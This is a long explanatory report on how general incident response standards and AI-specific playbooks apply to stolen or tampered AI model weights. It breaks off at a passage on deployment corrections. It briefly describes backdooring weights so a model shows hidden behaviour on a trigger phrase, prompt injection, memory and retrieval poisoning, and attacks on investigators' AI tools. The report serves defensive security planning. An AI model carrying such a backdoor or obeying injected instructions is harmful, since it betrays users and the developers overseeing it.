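# Incident response standards and playbooks for compromised AI model weights

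## What a playbook does and why stolen weights are an unusual loss

Incident response is the work of finding out what happened when someone breaks into an organisation's computer systems, limiting the damage, restoring service and learning from the episode. The field is several decades old, and its well-settled guidance developed around problems such as stolen customer records, fraud and ransomware. Companies that build large AI models can use the same guidance, but they also hold an asset that few other organisations have. A trained model is a set of files, and an intruder who copies those files has a working product. Security teams and governments have only begun to work out how far the general guidance serves these companies and where they need their own procedures.

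### Model weights and where copies of them sit

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps until the model predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to RAND, the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as the best of its day, are terabytes in size.

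Developers train such models on a training cluster of thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, connected by a fast network to one another and to shared storage. During a training run, the weights are split across the memory of accelerators in many machines and change at every step. The cluster periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, to storage. A checkpoint often includes the optimizer's state, which is the running statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Engineers use checkpoints to resume a run after a hardware fault, and a thief could use a stolen one to do the same. A long run can leave many checkpoints on disk.

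A finished model is copied to more places. Each group of inference servers, the machines that answer users' requests, needs a full copy in memory. A cloud company that sells access to the model may hold copies in its own data centres. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can often work through an interface, but letting them run the model themselves creates another copy. RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal deployment, the public API (application programming interface, through which customers' software sends requests) and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model.

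Each extra copy of the weights adds risk because a thief needs only one. RAND points out that a company can have comprehensive security everywhere else and still lose its weights through a less secure copy. The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of staff with authorised access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

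### Events, incidents and the documents that govern them

Much of the vocabulary of incident response comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current guide is Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a researcher's job loading a checkpoint. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so the term covers a flood that ruins a storage rack as well as an attack.

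An incident is narrower. Nelson and colleagues use the definition in a 2014 federal statute, which covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. It also covers violations of law or security policy, and imminent threats of them.

The important word for a model developer is "imminently". Under this definition, an intruder who has administrator credentials for the checkpoint store has already caused an incident, even if no data has left the network. Revision 3 includes a similar example, in which an attacker obtains administrative credentials at a software provider and so puts its customers' data at risk. Someone still has to judge whether an adverse event is an incident, and that often requires further analysis. The formal decision that it is one is called the declaration,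 and it activates the response plan and the emergency powers that go with it.

Those powers have to exist on paper beforehand, in documents of increasing detail:

- An incident response policy sets the rules and the authority behind them: scope, definitions, and which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. A line from one might read, "The head of security may take any system that holds model weights offline."
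- An incident response plan applies the policy across the whole organisation and assigns roles for every kind of incident. For example: "The incident commander, who directs the response from declaration to closure, calls the legal and communications leads within thirty minutes."
- A playbook sets out the ordered steps, decisions and contacts for one type of incident. For example: "On an alert for bulk reads of a checkpoint, block egress (traffic leaving the protected network), preserve the access logs, revoke the account, then ring the cloud provider's duty officer."

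No organisation can write a playbook for everything. Nelson and colleagues suggest documenting procedures for the most common types of incident and for important processes that staff may need urgently in an emergency, such as redeploying the system that authenticates every user. Known thefts of frontier weights are rare, so the case for a dedicated playbook rests on urgency rather than frequency, and on how little a developer can do once someone has stolen a copy.

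### Theft, tampering and distillation

Weight compromise means any unauthorised access to weights, and it includes two different kinds of harm. Weight theft is unauthorised copying, which is a loss of confidentiality. It leaves the original weights unchanged, and the developer's service may run as normal throughout. Weight tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone alters the weights without authorisation. An attacker might degrade the model, or train it to show a hidden behaviour only when a user types a particular phrase, and the developer might then ship the altered model to customers. Revision 3 gives a parallel from ordinary software, in which an attacker compromises a vendor's product and the vendor distributes the compromised version.

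A developer can undo tampering by restoring a clean checkpoint, if it kept one and can identify it, but backups can't undo theft. A single intrusion can involve both, since an account that can overwrite a checkpoint can usually read it, so responders who find one have reason to look for the other. NIST's definition of an incident covers both tampering and theft, while RAND's report covers only theft and leaves model integrity outside its scope.

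Distillation is different from stealing weights, although people often describe it as theft. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, explains that a "student" model learns to reproduce a "teacher" model's abilities by training on its outputs. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In adversarial distillation, an outsider collects the outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms of use, and typically sees nothing else of the teacher.

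On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models by AI companies based in China. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models over millions of requests since at least late 2024. They say the companies used APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies that hid where the requests came from. The agencies describe companies sending requests to a service and keeping its answers, not copying a weight file. Press coverage has blurred this distinction. A typical headline is Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

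Distillation and weight theft call for almost entirely different countermeasures. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' recommendations against distillation. Providers should verify customers' identities more strictly and look for accounts that are active around the clock in ways a human wouldn't be. They can also vary the answers they give to suspected distillers, or route them to a weaker model without telling them. These measures work because a distiller has to keep querying the provider's model, which a thief with a complete checkpoint doesn't need to do.

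Someone who steals a model's weights also ends up with the original model, while someone who distills it gets only an approximation. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the quality of a distilled model depends partly on how many outputs its makers collect and how much computing power they have to train it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that when the White House complained about distillation in April 2026, its science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of models that "appear to match" American capabilities at a fraction of the cost.

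RAND used a broader scope, covering "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. Its catalogue of 38 attack vectors includes both distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct the parameters themselves from a model's answers. That grouping makes sense for a company asking how a rival might obtain its model's abilities, but it is less useful for one deciding how to respond to an alert. Extraction is the one case that is hard to classify, because the attack arrives through the API, as distillation does, but full success would be weight theft.

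### Why a copied model cannot be recalled

After an ordinary data breach, much of the remedy is to make the stolen data useless. The company resets passwords, and banks cancel payment cards and issue new ones. A developer has no equivalent way to disable stolen weights. They do not depend on its servers, so the stolen model keeps working after the developer discovers the theft, and retraining or deleting the developer's own copy does not affect it. Even seizing the thief's disk gives little assurance, because it is hard to prove that the disk held the only stolen copy.

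Other losses are permanent too, such as a leaked medical history, which a hospital cannot reissue. RAND's examples include Operation Aurora, an espionage campaign that compromised trade secrets at Google and other American companies, and the theft of source code from Microsoft. But a competitor who steals source code or a design usually needs time and skilled staff to turn it into something that works, whereas with stolen weights most of that work has already been done.

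RAND identifies only two things that a thief who has the weights still needs. The first is computing power for inference, or running the model, which is far cheaper than training it. RAND's figures, from 2024, are a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated inference cost of less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The second is the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

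Encryption can add a third requirement, the decryption key. A thief cannot use an encrypted checkpoint without it, so an investigator would want to establish early whether the thief also got the key. But accelerators ordinarily compute on decrypted weights, so an intruder who reaches a running server may find them unencrypted. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data while a machine is processing it. RAND's experts widely agreed that it was the next strategic step, but in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for production use.

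The thief also escapes most of the developer's safeguards. The developer filters dangerous requests, logs what users ask and closes accounts on its own servers, so these measures don't cover a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals trained into the model, but someone who holds the weights can weaken them with further training. Much of the resulting harm may therefore fall on people who were never the developer's customers, which is why governments have become involved. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, chose the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign actor as one of three scenarios for a national emergency, and warned that this could significantly undermine the US government's ability to respond.

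The severity of a theft depends on the model. Commercial value fades as better models appear, sometimes within months. A dangerous capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon, does not fade in the same way, because a model can enable that harm without being the best available. Many developers publish their models' weights, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of those. The problem of recalling stolen weights therefore arises for closed models, and is most serious for those whose abilities the developer has judged too risky to release.

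### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report has shaped how developers and governments talk about protecting weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and national security officials, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most professional opportunists, and SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. The experts largely agreed about the lowest two levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest attackers.

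Later work has concentrated on the top level, SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, proposed a national effort to reach it. A task force of more than 50 participants, hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology, set out to write a roadmap and a standard (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in May 2026, is a first revision of such a standard. Developers seem to be well short of that level. In an undated talk, *Security*, the head of the task force guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and she stressed that none of them states this publicly.

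RAND's security levels measure how hard it is to steal a model and cover little of the aftermath. RAND asks for basic incident response capabilities at SL1, and for protocols, funding and incident reporting at SL2. It explicitly excludes planning to limit the harm after a theft.

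## What the general standards say, stage by stage

RAND's security levels end with the theft of a model, and the general incident response standards cover what comes next. According to *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, two frameworks dominate practice: the NIST guide and a six-step cycle associated with the SANS Institute, an American company that trains security staff. They cover much the same work but divide it differently. NIST changed its model in 2025, so responders now meet three sets of headings for the same work.

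### Four phases and six steps

The second revision of the *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (Cichonski, Millar and colleagues, 2012) was NIST's main text on incident response from August 2012 to April 2025. It divides the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

In the preparation phase, an organisation trains a response team, buys its tools and tries to prevent incidents. The equipment Cichonski and colleagues list includes spare laptops, chain-of-custody forms (which record who has handled a piece of evidence) and cryptographic hashes of critical files. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. If someone alters the file, its new hash will almost certainly differ from the stored one, so comparing the two can reveal tampering.

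According to the guide, the hardest part for many organisations is working out whether an incident has happened at all. Intrusion sensors can produce thousands or even millions of alerts a day. The guide distinguishes precursors, signs that an incident may be coming, from indicators, signs that one may have happened or be under way. Most attacks have no precursors that the target could detect.

Responders then limit the damage, remove the intruder and restore service. Cichonski and colleagues expected them to return often to detection and analysis during this phase, for example to check whether malware has spread to more machines while they are removing it from the first ones. Afterwards the organisation reports on the cause, the cost and the steps that would prevent a repeat. It then returns to the preparation stage and uses those findings to get ready for the next incident.

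The SANS cycle has six steps: preparation, identification, containment, eradication, recovery and lessons learned. Fraser (2017), in *A Practical Example of Incident Response to a Network Based Attack*, described a process with these six phases as commonly accepted. Kral (2012), in *Incident Handler's Handbook*, explained what each step involves:

- Preparation covers policy, contacts, tools and drills. It also covers access, since responders may need extra permissions that an administrator grants for the incident and removes afterwards.
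- Identification means deciding whether a departure from normal is an incident and how far it extends. Kral recommended at least two handlers, one to assess the incident and one to help gather evidence.
- Containment starts with quick measures, such as isolating part of the network. The team then takes a forensic image, an exact copy of the affected disks, before anyone wipes them. Longer-lasting repairs follow, so that the business can keep running while staff build clean systems.
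- Eradication removes whatever the attacker left behind, usually by wiping a machine and reinstalling it from a known good image.
- Recovery returns systems to production under test and observation.
- Lessons learned calls for a written report and a meeting, ideally within two weeks of the incident.

Kral advised following the steps in sequence because each builds on the one before. The SANS incident handling course now teaches a looser model called the Dynamic Approach to Incident Response. Once the team has verified an incident, it repeats scoping, containment, eradication and recovery for as long as new information arrives. Jon Gorenflo, who teaches the course, explained in a 2026 SANS Institute article that real incidents do not unfold in a straight line and that their scope almost always grows.

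Gorenflo's example starts with a stolen password and one affected workstation. While containing the incident, analysts find a hidden mechanism that lets the attacker return, so they search the whole company for signs of it. They find an address that the attacker used, so the team returns to containment. The loop ends when the team and the organisation's decision-makers judge that they have fully dealt with the incident.

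### Why NIST replaced the loop

Nelson and colleagues dropped the 2012 model because incidents have changed. At that time, they write, incidents were relatively rare and narrow in scope, and an organisation usually recovered within a day or two, so it made sense for a separate team to handle response as a separate activity, with a formal review at the end. Incidents are now frequent and far more damaging, and recovery often takes weeks or months. An organisation that waits until recovery is over to share its lessons leaves the same weakness open in the meantime, so Nelson and colleagues want staff to share many lessons as soon as they identify them.

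Revision 3 takes its new structure from version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0), a general catalogue of security outcomes grouped into six Functions. Govern covers strategy and policy, Identify covers understanding the organisation's risks, and Protect covers safeguards. These three make up preparation, although they support all of an organisation's security work, not only incident response. The response itself consists of Detect, Respond and Recover. Under Improvement, a category within Identify, the organisation collects lessons from all six Functions at any time and uses them to adjust all six.

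NIST became less insistent on this model after the April 2024 draft, in which Nelson and colleagues adopted the CSF Functions as NIST's new model of incident response. In the final version, they tell organisations to use whichever life cycle suits them best. The guide is also voluntary for companies outside government, so a developer whose security team already works with the SANS steps need not rename them.

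The table below shows how the terms correspond. It combines NIST's mapping of the old phases to the new Functions with Kral's description of the SANS steps.

| Revision 2 phase | SANS steps | CSF 2.0 Functions | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect | The Functions cover all cybersecurity risk management. Kral's step is mostly about readying the response team. |
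| Detection and analysis | Identification | Detect, plus Improvement | Triage, prioritisation, root-cause analysis and notification all belong to Respond in Revision 3. |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Containment, eradication, recovery | Respond and Recover, plus Improvement | Kral includes the rebuilding of systems in eradication. In Revision 3 it belongs to Recover. |
| Post-incident activity | Lessons learned | Improvement | Improvement runs throughout. The after-action report belongs to Recover. |

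The overlap between eradication and recovery could cause confusion during an incident. If a responder trained on Kral's handbook reports that eradication is complete, they may mean that clean machines are ready to go back into service. A colleague who works from Revision 3 may understand only that the intruder's accounts and tools are gone.

### From declaration to closure

Most of Revision 3 is two long tables, one for preparation and improvement and one for the response. Each row holds an outcome from CSF 2.0, a priority and often some advice. Each outcome has a code, such as DE.AE-08, where DE stands for Detect, AE for the category Adverse Event Analysis, and 08 is the number of the outcome.

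Nelson and colleagues rate an outcome High if it is a core incident response activity for most organisations, Medium if it supports incident response directly, and Low if it supports it indirectly. They rate every row in the response table High, so a developer cannot use the ratings to decide which response task to fund first. They encourage organisations to set their own priorities.

The preparation table has more variety, and several of its rows bear on weights:

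- ID.AM-07 (Medium) covers inventories of data, with the owner, classification and location of each item. Responders can use such an inventory to work out what an intruder may have reached, and for a developer it would list every checkpoint.
- PR.PS-04 (Medium) covers logs, which preserve the information that the later stages rely on.
- PR.DS-11 (High) covers backups. Nelson and colleagues note their value for recovery when an incident has affected the integrity or availability of data. They do not mention confidentiality, the loss at issue in weight theft.
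- GV.RM-03 (Medium) asks that decisions during an incident take account of other risks to the organisation, and its list of examples includes safety and AI.

All the outcomes below are rated High. The response begins with declaration (DE.AE-08), when staff compare their findings with the organisation's written criteria for an incident. Nelson and colleagues tell them to apply the criteria to "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity and to consider known false positives. Because assumed characteristics count, a team can declare an incident before it has proof.

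The organisation then carries out its response plan with any outside parties concerned (RS.MA-01). Nelson and colleagues suggest naming a lead for each incident. The organisation may also call in a contracted response firm and start other plans, such as its business continuity plan.

Triage (RS.MA-02) is a quick check that the incident is real, with a first estimate of its severity and urgency. The same row calls for a channel through which outsiders can report suspected incidents, and for staff to take those reports seriously. In a fuller review, responders then sort incidents by type, such as data breach, ransomware, account takeover or denial of service, and set their priority (RS.MA-03). Data breach comes closest to weight theft, but Revision 3 does not define the term and tells organisations to define it themselves. A developer would have to decide in advance whether a stolen checkpoint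 counts.

The team also has to choose a strategy at this point. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and watching the attacker for longer, which may reveal more about the intrusion. They call assessing overall risk and setting priorities perhaps the most critical decisions in the process. The factors they suggest include how critical the asset is, how far the attack has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and how recoverable the damage is.

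If the first response is not enough, the team can escalate the incident, which generally means adding people or time, or elevate it, which means involving more senior managers (RS.MA-04). The team uses separate criteria to decide when to begin recovery (RS.MA-05), and these should account for the disruption that recovery itself may cause.

The team investigates the incident alongside this work, reconstructing the sequence of events and looking for the root cause (RS.AN-03). It keeps protected records of its own actions (RS.AN-06) and collects data while preserving its integrity and a record of its origin (RS.AN-07). Nelson and colleagues don't consider formal chain-of-custody procedures necessary for every incident, but they treat the data as evidence either way and ask organisations to consider a possible prosecution when deciding what to keep.

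NIST considers estimating an incident's magnitude (RS.AN-08) to be often one of the most challenging parts of incident response. Responders should search the assets an attacker might have targeted, as well as those already showing signs of intrusion. For a company with dozens of checkpoints and several data centres, this means searching many systems. If the search is superficial, the incident can continue unnoticed elsewhere.

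Containment (RS.MI-01) means stopping an incident from spreading. Written criteria make it easier and faster to choose a containment measure. Nelson and colleagues suggest deciding how long each measure should last, whether hours, two weeks or permanently. They recommend that handlers be able to act manually even where software contains some threats automatically. They also suggest considering whether to authorise internet and cloud providers to contain certain types of incident on the organisation's behalf.

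Some organisations instead divert the attacker into an isolated environment and observe them there. Nelson and colleagues say the response team should discuss this with the legal department first, because the delay gives the attacker time to gain more access. The team then moves to eradication (RS.MI-02), removing malware, disabling the accounts the attacker used and closing the vulnerabilities.

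Notification has its own category. The response plan should contain criteria for notifying law enforcement and regulators, and designated staff should contact them once management approves (RS.CO-02). The company should also notify human resources if an insider acted maliciously (RS.CO-03).

The recovery outcomes cover returning systems and data to working order. Staff choose recovery actions by criteria in the plan (RC.RP-02) and check backups for signs of compromise before using them (RC.RP-03). They fix the root causes before any restored system goes back into production (RC.RP-05) and confirm with system owners that normal operations have resumed (RC.RP-04). Nelson and colleagues think it may be necessary to replace the hardware of every compromised machine after an intrusion by a highly sophisticated attacker whose methods are only partly known. On a training cluster, this could mean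 replacing thousands of accelerators.

Finally, someone declares the end of recovery "based on criteria", and the team completes an after-action report (RC.RP-06). Nelson and colleagues do not suggest any criteria.

### Roles and the authority to act

Incident handlers once did almost all of this work themselves, but Nelson and colleagues now expect a much wider group to take part. Handlers verify the incident, gather evidence and limit the damage. They may be employees, contractors or people on call from a partner or a law enforcement agency. Engineers and administrators help with the technical work. Lawyers review plans and supplier contracts in advance and advise on matters such as prosecution. Specialists in media relations, human resources and building security join when needed.

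Leadership oversees and funds the response. According to Nelson and colleagues, it also "may have decision-making authority" over measures with serious consequences, such as taking a critical service offline. Because they write "may", each organisation has to decide whether a handler who sees data leaving the network at night can take the service offline or must wake an executive first. Nelson and colleagues recommend that policies document every incident response role and that everyone involved have the authority their responsibilities require (GV.RR-02, rated Medium), but they do not specify which roles should make which decisions.

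The older texts are more definite than Revision 3 about who leads a response and who decides when to restore operations. Cichonski and colleagues wanted a single employee, with at least one designated alternate, in charge of incident response. They noted that larger teams often also appoint an incident lead, who is held accountable for handling a specific incident. Revision 3 suggests considering a lead for each incident. Kral gave the final decision on when to restore operations to the people who own or operate the system, with the response team advising them. Under Revision 3, asset owners offer insight into priorities, receive updates and help to confirm that restoration has worked, but the guide does not give them the final decision. At an AI developer, the owner of a training cluster may be the research team that wants to resume its run, so the company's choice of guidance affects whether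 that team makes the decision.

Outside providers raise a similar problem. Cichonski and colleagues observe that organisations are often unwilling to let a contractor make operational decisions, such as disconnecting a web server. They describe an arrangement in which the contractor supplies data and recommendations and the internal team decides. Nelson and colleagues are more open to delegation if the contract states who may act on the organisation's behalf and what the provider may not do.

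According to the general standards, involving providers helps because they can compare events across many customers and may notice an attack before the victim does. A provider also has privileged access to its customers' systems, so the plan has to allow for the possibility that the provider or one of its employees is the source of the breach. Both points apply to a developer that trains or serves its models in someone else's data centre.

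### The argument over procedural detail

Nelson and colleagues write that the details of how to respond change so often, and vary so much between technologies and organisations, that a single static publication can no longer keep up. Their guide therefore concentrates on risk management and refers readers elsewhere for procedures. NIST maintains a project page with links to further resources, which it can update without issuing a new version of the guide.

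Kral's handbook, for example, recommends that responders carry a Windows XP start-up disk, which is of little use today. General outcomes last longer because they don't depend on particular software. An instruction to check backups before restoring them applies to both a payroll database and a checkpoint store. The CSF structure also lets a security team describe incident response in terms that executives and auditors may already know, and NIST's online tools connect each outcome to specific security controls.

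Revision 3 gives responders less practical instruction than Revision 2 did. Tandem's *Updated NIST Incident Response Guidance SP 800-61 Rev. 3*, a software vendor's blog post, describes Revision 2 as written like a playbook for responders and Revision 3 as more like a best practices guide for management. The contents list of Revision 2 supports that description. In that 2012 guide, Cichonski and colleagues included sections on choosing a containment strategy and handling evidence, a checklist, practice scenarios and steps for a crisis. Little of this depends on a particular technology, and they said readers could follow their guidelines on any hardware or operating system. Rapid change is therefore a weaker reason for cutting the checklist and crisis steps than for cutting advice about specific tools. Nelson and colleagues also explain the cuts by saying that other NIST publications and federal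 guidance cover some of the removed material in more depth.

The older models did not give complete instructions. Cichonski and colleagues considered it infeasible to write step-by-step procedures for every incident, and advised organisations to prepare for common methods of attack. According to a paper on the SANS Institute website, the six-step approach leaves the details to the individual investigator, with inconsistent results and unpredictable timescales. A developer protecting weights would have had to write its own procedures under either revision. Revision 3 no longer provides a ready-made outline to start from, but the developer can still borrow the one in Revision 2, even though NIST has formally superseded that document.

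For current procedures, Nelson and colleagues point to CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal civilian agencies. They refer readers to separate NIST guides on recovery (2016), sharing threat information (2016) and running exercises (2006). All of these are also static publications and years older than Revision 3, so moving the detail elsewhere has not made it more current. Outside the United States, many organisations look to ISO/IEC 27035, a multi-part international standard on managing security incidents that includes a part on response operations. These documents are general, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has since written its own interpretation of the same stages for AI systems.

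## What the AI-specific playbooks cover

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) follows the stages of the general standards and adds advice on AI systems at each. The coalition is a project of OASIS, a standards body, and most of the framework's editors work for technology companies such as Cisco, Trend Micro, IBM and Microsoft. The cover is dated 27 October 2025. An approval line inside gives the year as 2026, evidently a misprint, since the copyright notice is from 2025.

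The coalition wrote the framework to supplement general incident response documents such as NIST's. It concentrates on three kinds of system: large language models; retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to a user's prompt; and agents, which plan tasks and use tools such as web search. After a weight theft, a developer would want guidance that the general standards lack, above all on how to respond to a loss that no backup can repair. The coalition's advice is useful for preparation but much less useful once someone has taken a copy.

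### The coalition's advice at each stage

The table below lists the coalition's advice for each NIST Function and SANS step. The last column is an assessment of how much each item would help after weight theft.

| CSF 2.0 Function | SANS step | The coalition's advice for AI systems | Value after weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Preparation | Decide who may put new weights into production, how often to update model cards (documents that describe a model and its limits) and how soon to disclose a supply-chain compromise. | Limited. The rule on weights covers changing the model in service, not copying it. |
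| Identify | Preparation | Keep inventories of datasets, model files, prompts and software dependencies. Assess risks, including model exfiltration. | High. Responders can see which copies an intruder could have reached. |
| Protect | Preparation | Encrypt checkpoints, restrict access to inference APIs, and filter inputs and outputs. | High for encryption, if the thief did not also get the key. |
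| Detect | Identification | Set up proper monitoring and telemetry. | Depends on what the company logs. |
| Respond | Containment and eradication | Swap in a safe snapshot of the model, slow down APIs, revoke leaked keys, remove root causes and tell affected users. | Mixed. Revoking keys can stop further copying, but a snapshot cannot. |
| Recover | Recovery | Rebuild or retrain from a trusted baseline, then test robustness, bias and performance. | None for the stolen copy. |
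| Improvement (within Identify) | Lessons learned | Use records of the incident in later training, update threat models and share anonymised details of the attack. | Some. It may prevent a second theft. |

In its advice on dealing with regulators, the Coalition for Secure AI also treats attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility as breaches, which would make a stolen checkpoint a data breach. Revision 3 leaves that decision to each organisation. The coalition cites no law for its position and tells companies to consult lawyers about reporting. A developer could still adopt the position in its own criteria for declaring an incident.

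The headings may confuse responders. The coalition says it follows the life cycle in Revision 3, but its detailed workflow uses the four phases of Revision 2, and its executive summary uses five phases.

### Logs that follow the conversation

The framework includes ten types of telemetry, the data that systems record about their own activity. Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording:

- each use of the model, with its length and speed
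- attempts at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads
- harmful or private content in the model's answers
- drift, meaning gradual change in a model's inputs or outputs
- the steps that agents take
- calls to outside tools
- document retrieval in RAG systems
- messages in the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data
- confirmed or suspected incidents
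- deployments, updates, shutdowns and failures.

The last of these relates most directly to the weights. The coalition suggests using it to spot unauthorised deployments and tampering with model versions. Neither use would detect someone who reads a checkpoint from storage and sends it out of the network, because that person does not deploy or update anything.

The coalition also names twelve attributes to log. If an intruder used a stolen administrator account to copy a checkpoint, the time, account, model version and perhaps session number would be useful. The other eight would normally be empty because they describe a model answering a request: the prompt, answer, token count, response time, documents retrieved, tools used, model's confidence and any drift.

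Other parts of the framework partly fill this gap. They recommend tracking how people access data and use computing resources, collecting network traffic as evidence, and logging flows at the network boundary. A security team that followed all this advice would probably have the records it needed to investigate a large transfer, but it would still have to work out for itself what normal checkpoint traffic looks like and when to raise an alarm.

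### Containment, evidence and rollback

Some of the coalition's short-term containment measures, such as isolating components, restricting access, and blocking users or network addresses, would interrupt a theft in progress. Emergency prompt filters would not, and neither would most of the advice for particular types of system, such as resetting an agent's memory or lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

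Much of the rest relies on rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends it during both containment and eradication. Rollback is a sensible response to tampering, but it would not stop someone from running a stolen copy elsewhere. After a theft, the developer's own weights would still pass every test the coalition suggests.

The advice on evidence also suits tampering better than theft. The coalition tells responders to make forensic copies before containment and lists copies of model weights among the evidence to preserve. Such a copy is valuable after tampering because the altered weights may be the only full record of what the attacker changed. If an attacker has only read the weights, investigators can identify the file from its hash and will learn more from access logs and network records than from a copy.

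An extra full copy gives a thief one more place to steal the model from, and a forensic server may be less secure than the original store. Copying a two-terabyte checkpoint over a ten-gigabit link also takes almost half an hour at full speed. If the team waits for the copy to finish before containing the incident, the intruder can stay active during that time.

Most of the forensic advice is about reconstructing conversations. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so investigators need the original record. The coalition suggests asking whether an attacker bypassed safeguards, altered prompts, obtained harmful or sensitive content, or otherwise manipulated data or systems. Investigators of a weight theft would instead start by finding out which files the intruder read, how much data left the network and whether the intruder also took the decryption keys.

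The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may target the AI tools investigators use to analyse evidence, and suggests running those tools in isolated environments. This is particularly relevant to developers, because the model a developer normally uses to read logs may be the one it suspects has been tampered with.

### CACAO and the six sample playbooks

The coalition recommends writing playbooks in the CACAO (Collaborative Automated Course of Action Operations) format. OASIS publishes the specification, now in version 2.0. A CACAO playbook is a structured text file that both people and software can read. It lists the steps of a response, the commands each step involves, who or what carries them out, and which systems they affect. Organisations can exchange these files even if they use different security products, and a digital signature lets the recipient check that nobody has altered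 the file.

Coalition for Secure AI describes eight types of step:

- A start step opens the workflow, and an end step closes it.
- An action step carries out commands, which may be a script or an instruction to a person.
- A playbook-action step runs another playbook.
- A parallel step runs several steps at once and waits for all of them to finish.
- An if step tests a condition and follows one of two branches.
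- A while step repeats its contents for as long as a condition holds.
- A switch step chooses among several branches.

A developer could build a weight theft playbook from these step types. A parallel step would block outbound traffic from the checkpoint store while preserving the access logs. An if step would test whether the intruder had also reached the decryption keys. A switch step would select contacts based on whether the copy was stolen from the company's own data centre, a cloud provider or an outside evaluator. Because an action can be an instruction to a person, the company could automate the first steps and leave a costly decision, such as stopping a training run, to a manager.

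None of the Coalition for Secure AI's six sample playbooks covers model theft, although the coalition lists it as a type of incident and gives "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage" as an example of a playbook a company might want. One sample covers prompt injection. Three cover attackers who plant false material in an agent's memory or in the documents and labels that a RAG system retrieves. The other two cover poisoned training data and the abuse of stolen cloud credentials.

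The training data playbook is of little use against weight tampering. Software scans a dataset for anomalies and a person reviews the results, but the playbook has no steps for containment or recovery. The scan also covers only the training data, so it would not detect that an intruder had overwritten a finished checkpoint.

The cloud credentials playbook comes closest to covering weight theft. It corresponds to one of the framework's case studies, the 2019 breach at Capital One. An attacker exploited a misconfigured firewall to make one of the bank's servers request temporary credentials from its cloud provider. She used them to copy about 30 gigabytes from more than 700 storage areas, which held data on over 106 million people. The bank had logs of the activity but learned of the theft from an outsider.

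In the playbook, responders isolate the affected server, disable its keys and alert the security team. They then remove excessive permissions, use storage logs to establish what the attacker took, and notify regulators and customers. Finally, they record the lessons and close the incident.

Most of these steps would also work for a checkpoint store. The playbook has no step for cutting off a transfer in progress, which matters more for a checkpoint because several terabytes take much longer to move than 30 gigabytes. It also has no step for judging how dangerous the stolen asset is. Closing the incident straight after notification would be too early for most serious weight thefts, since the thief may have only just begun to use the model.

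Five of the six samples use a "decision" step and give their type as "incident-response", but neither term is in the coalition's own lists of CACAO terms. Software that applied the format strictly would probably reject these five. The samples are easier to use as outlines than as files to load into a security system.

### Deployment corrections and the loss of control

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out a framework specifically for developers of frontier models. It appeared two years before the coalition's framework and covers models that prove dangerous after release. A deployment correction is a restriction the developer places on such a model. It can block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove features or forbid particular uses. The most drastic correction is a shutdown,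 which can mean withdrawing the model from sale, cutting power to the machines that run it, or destroying the model.

O'Brien and colleagues based their four stages on NIST's 2012 guide:

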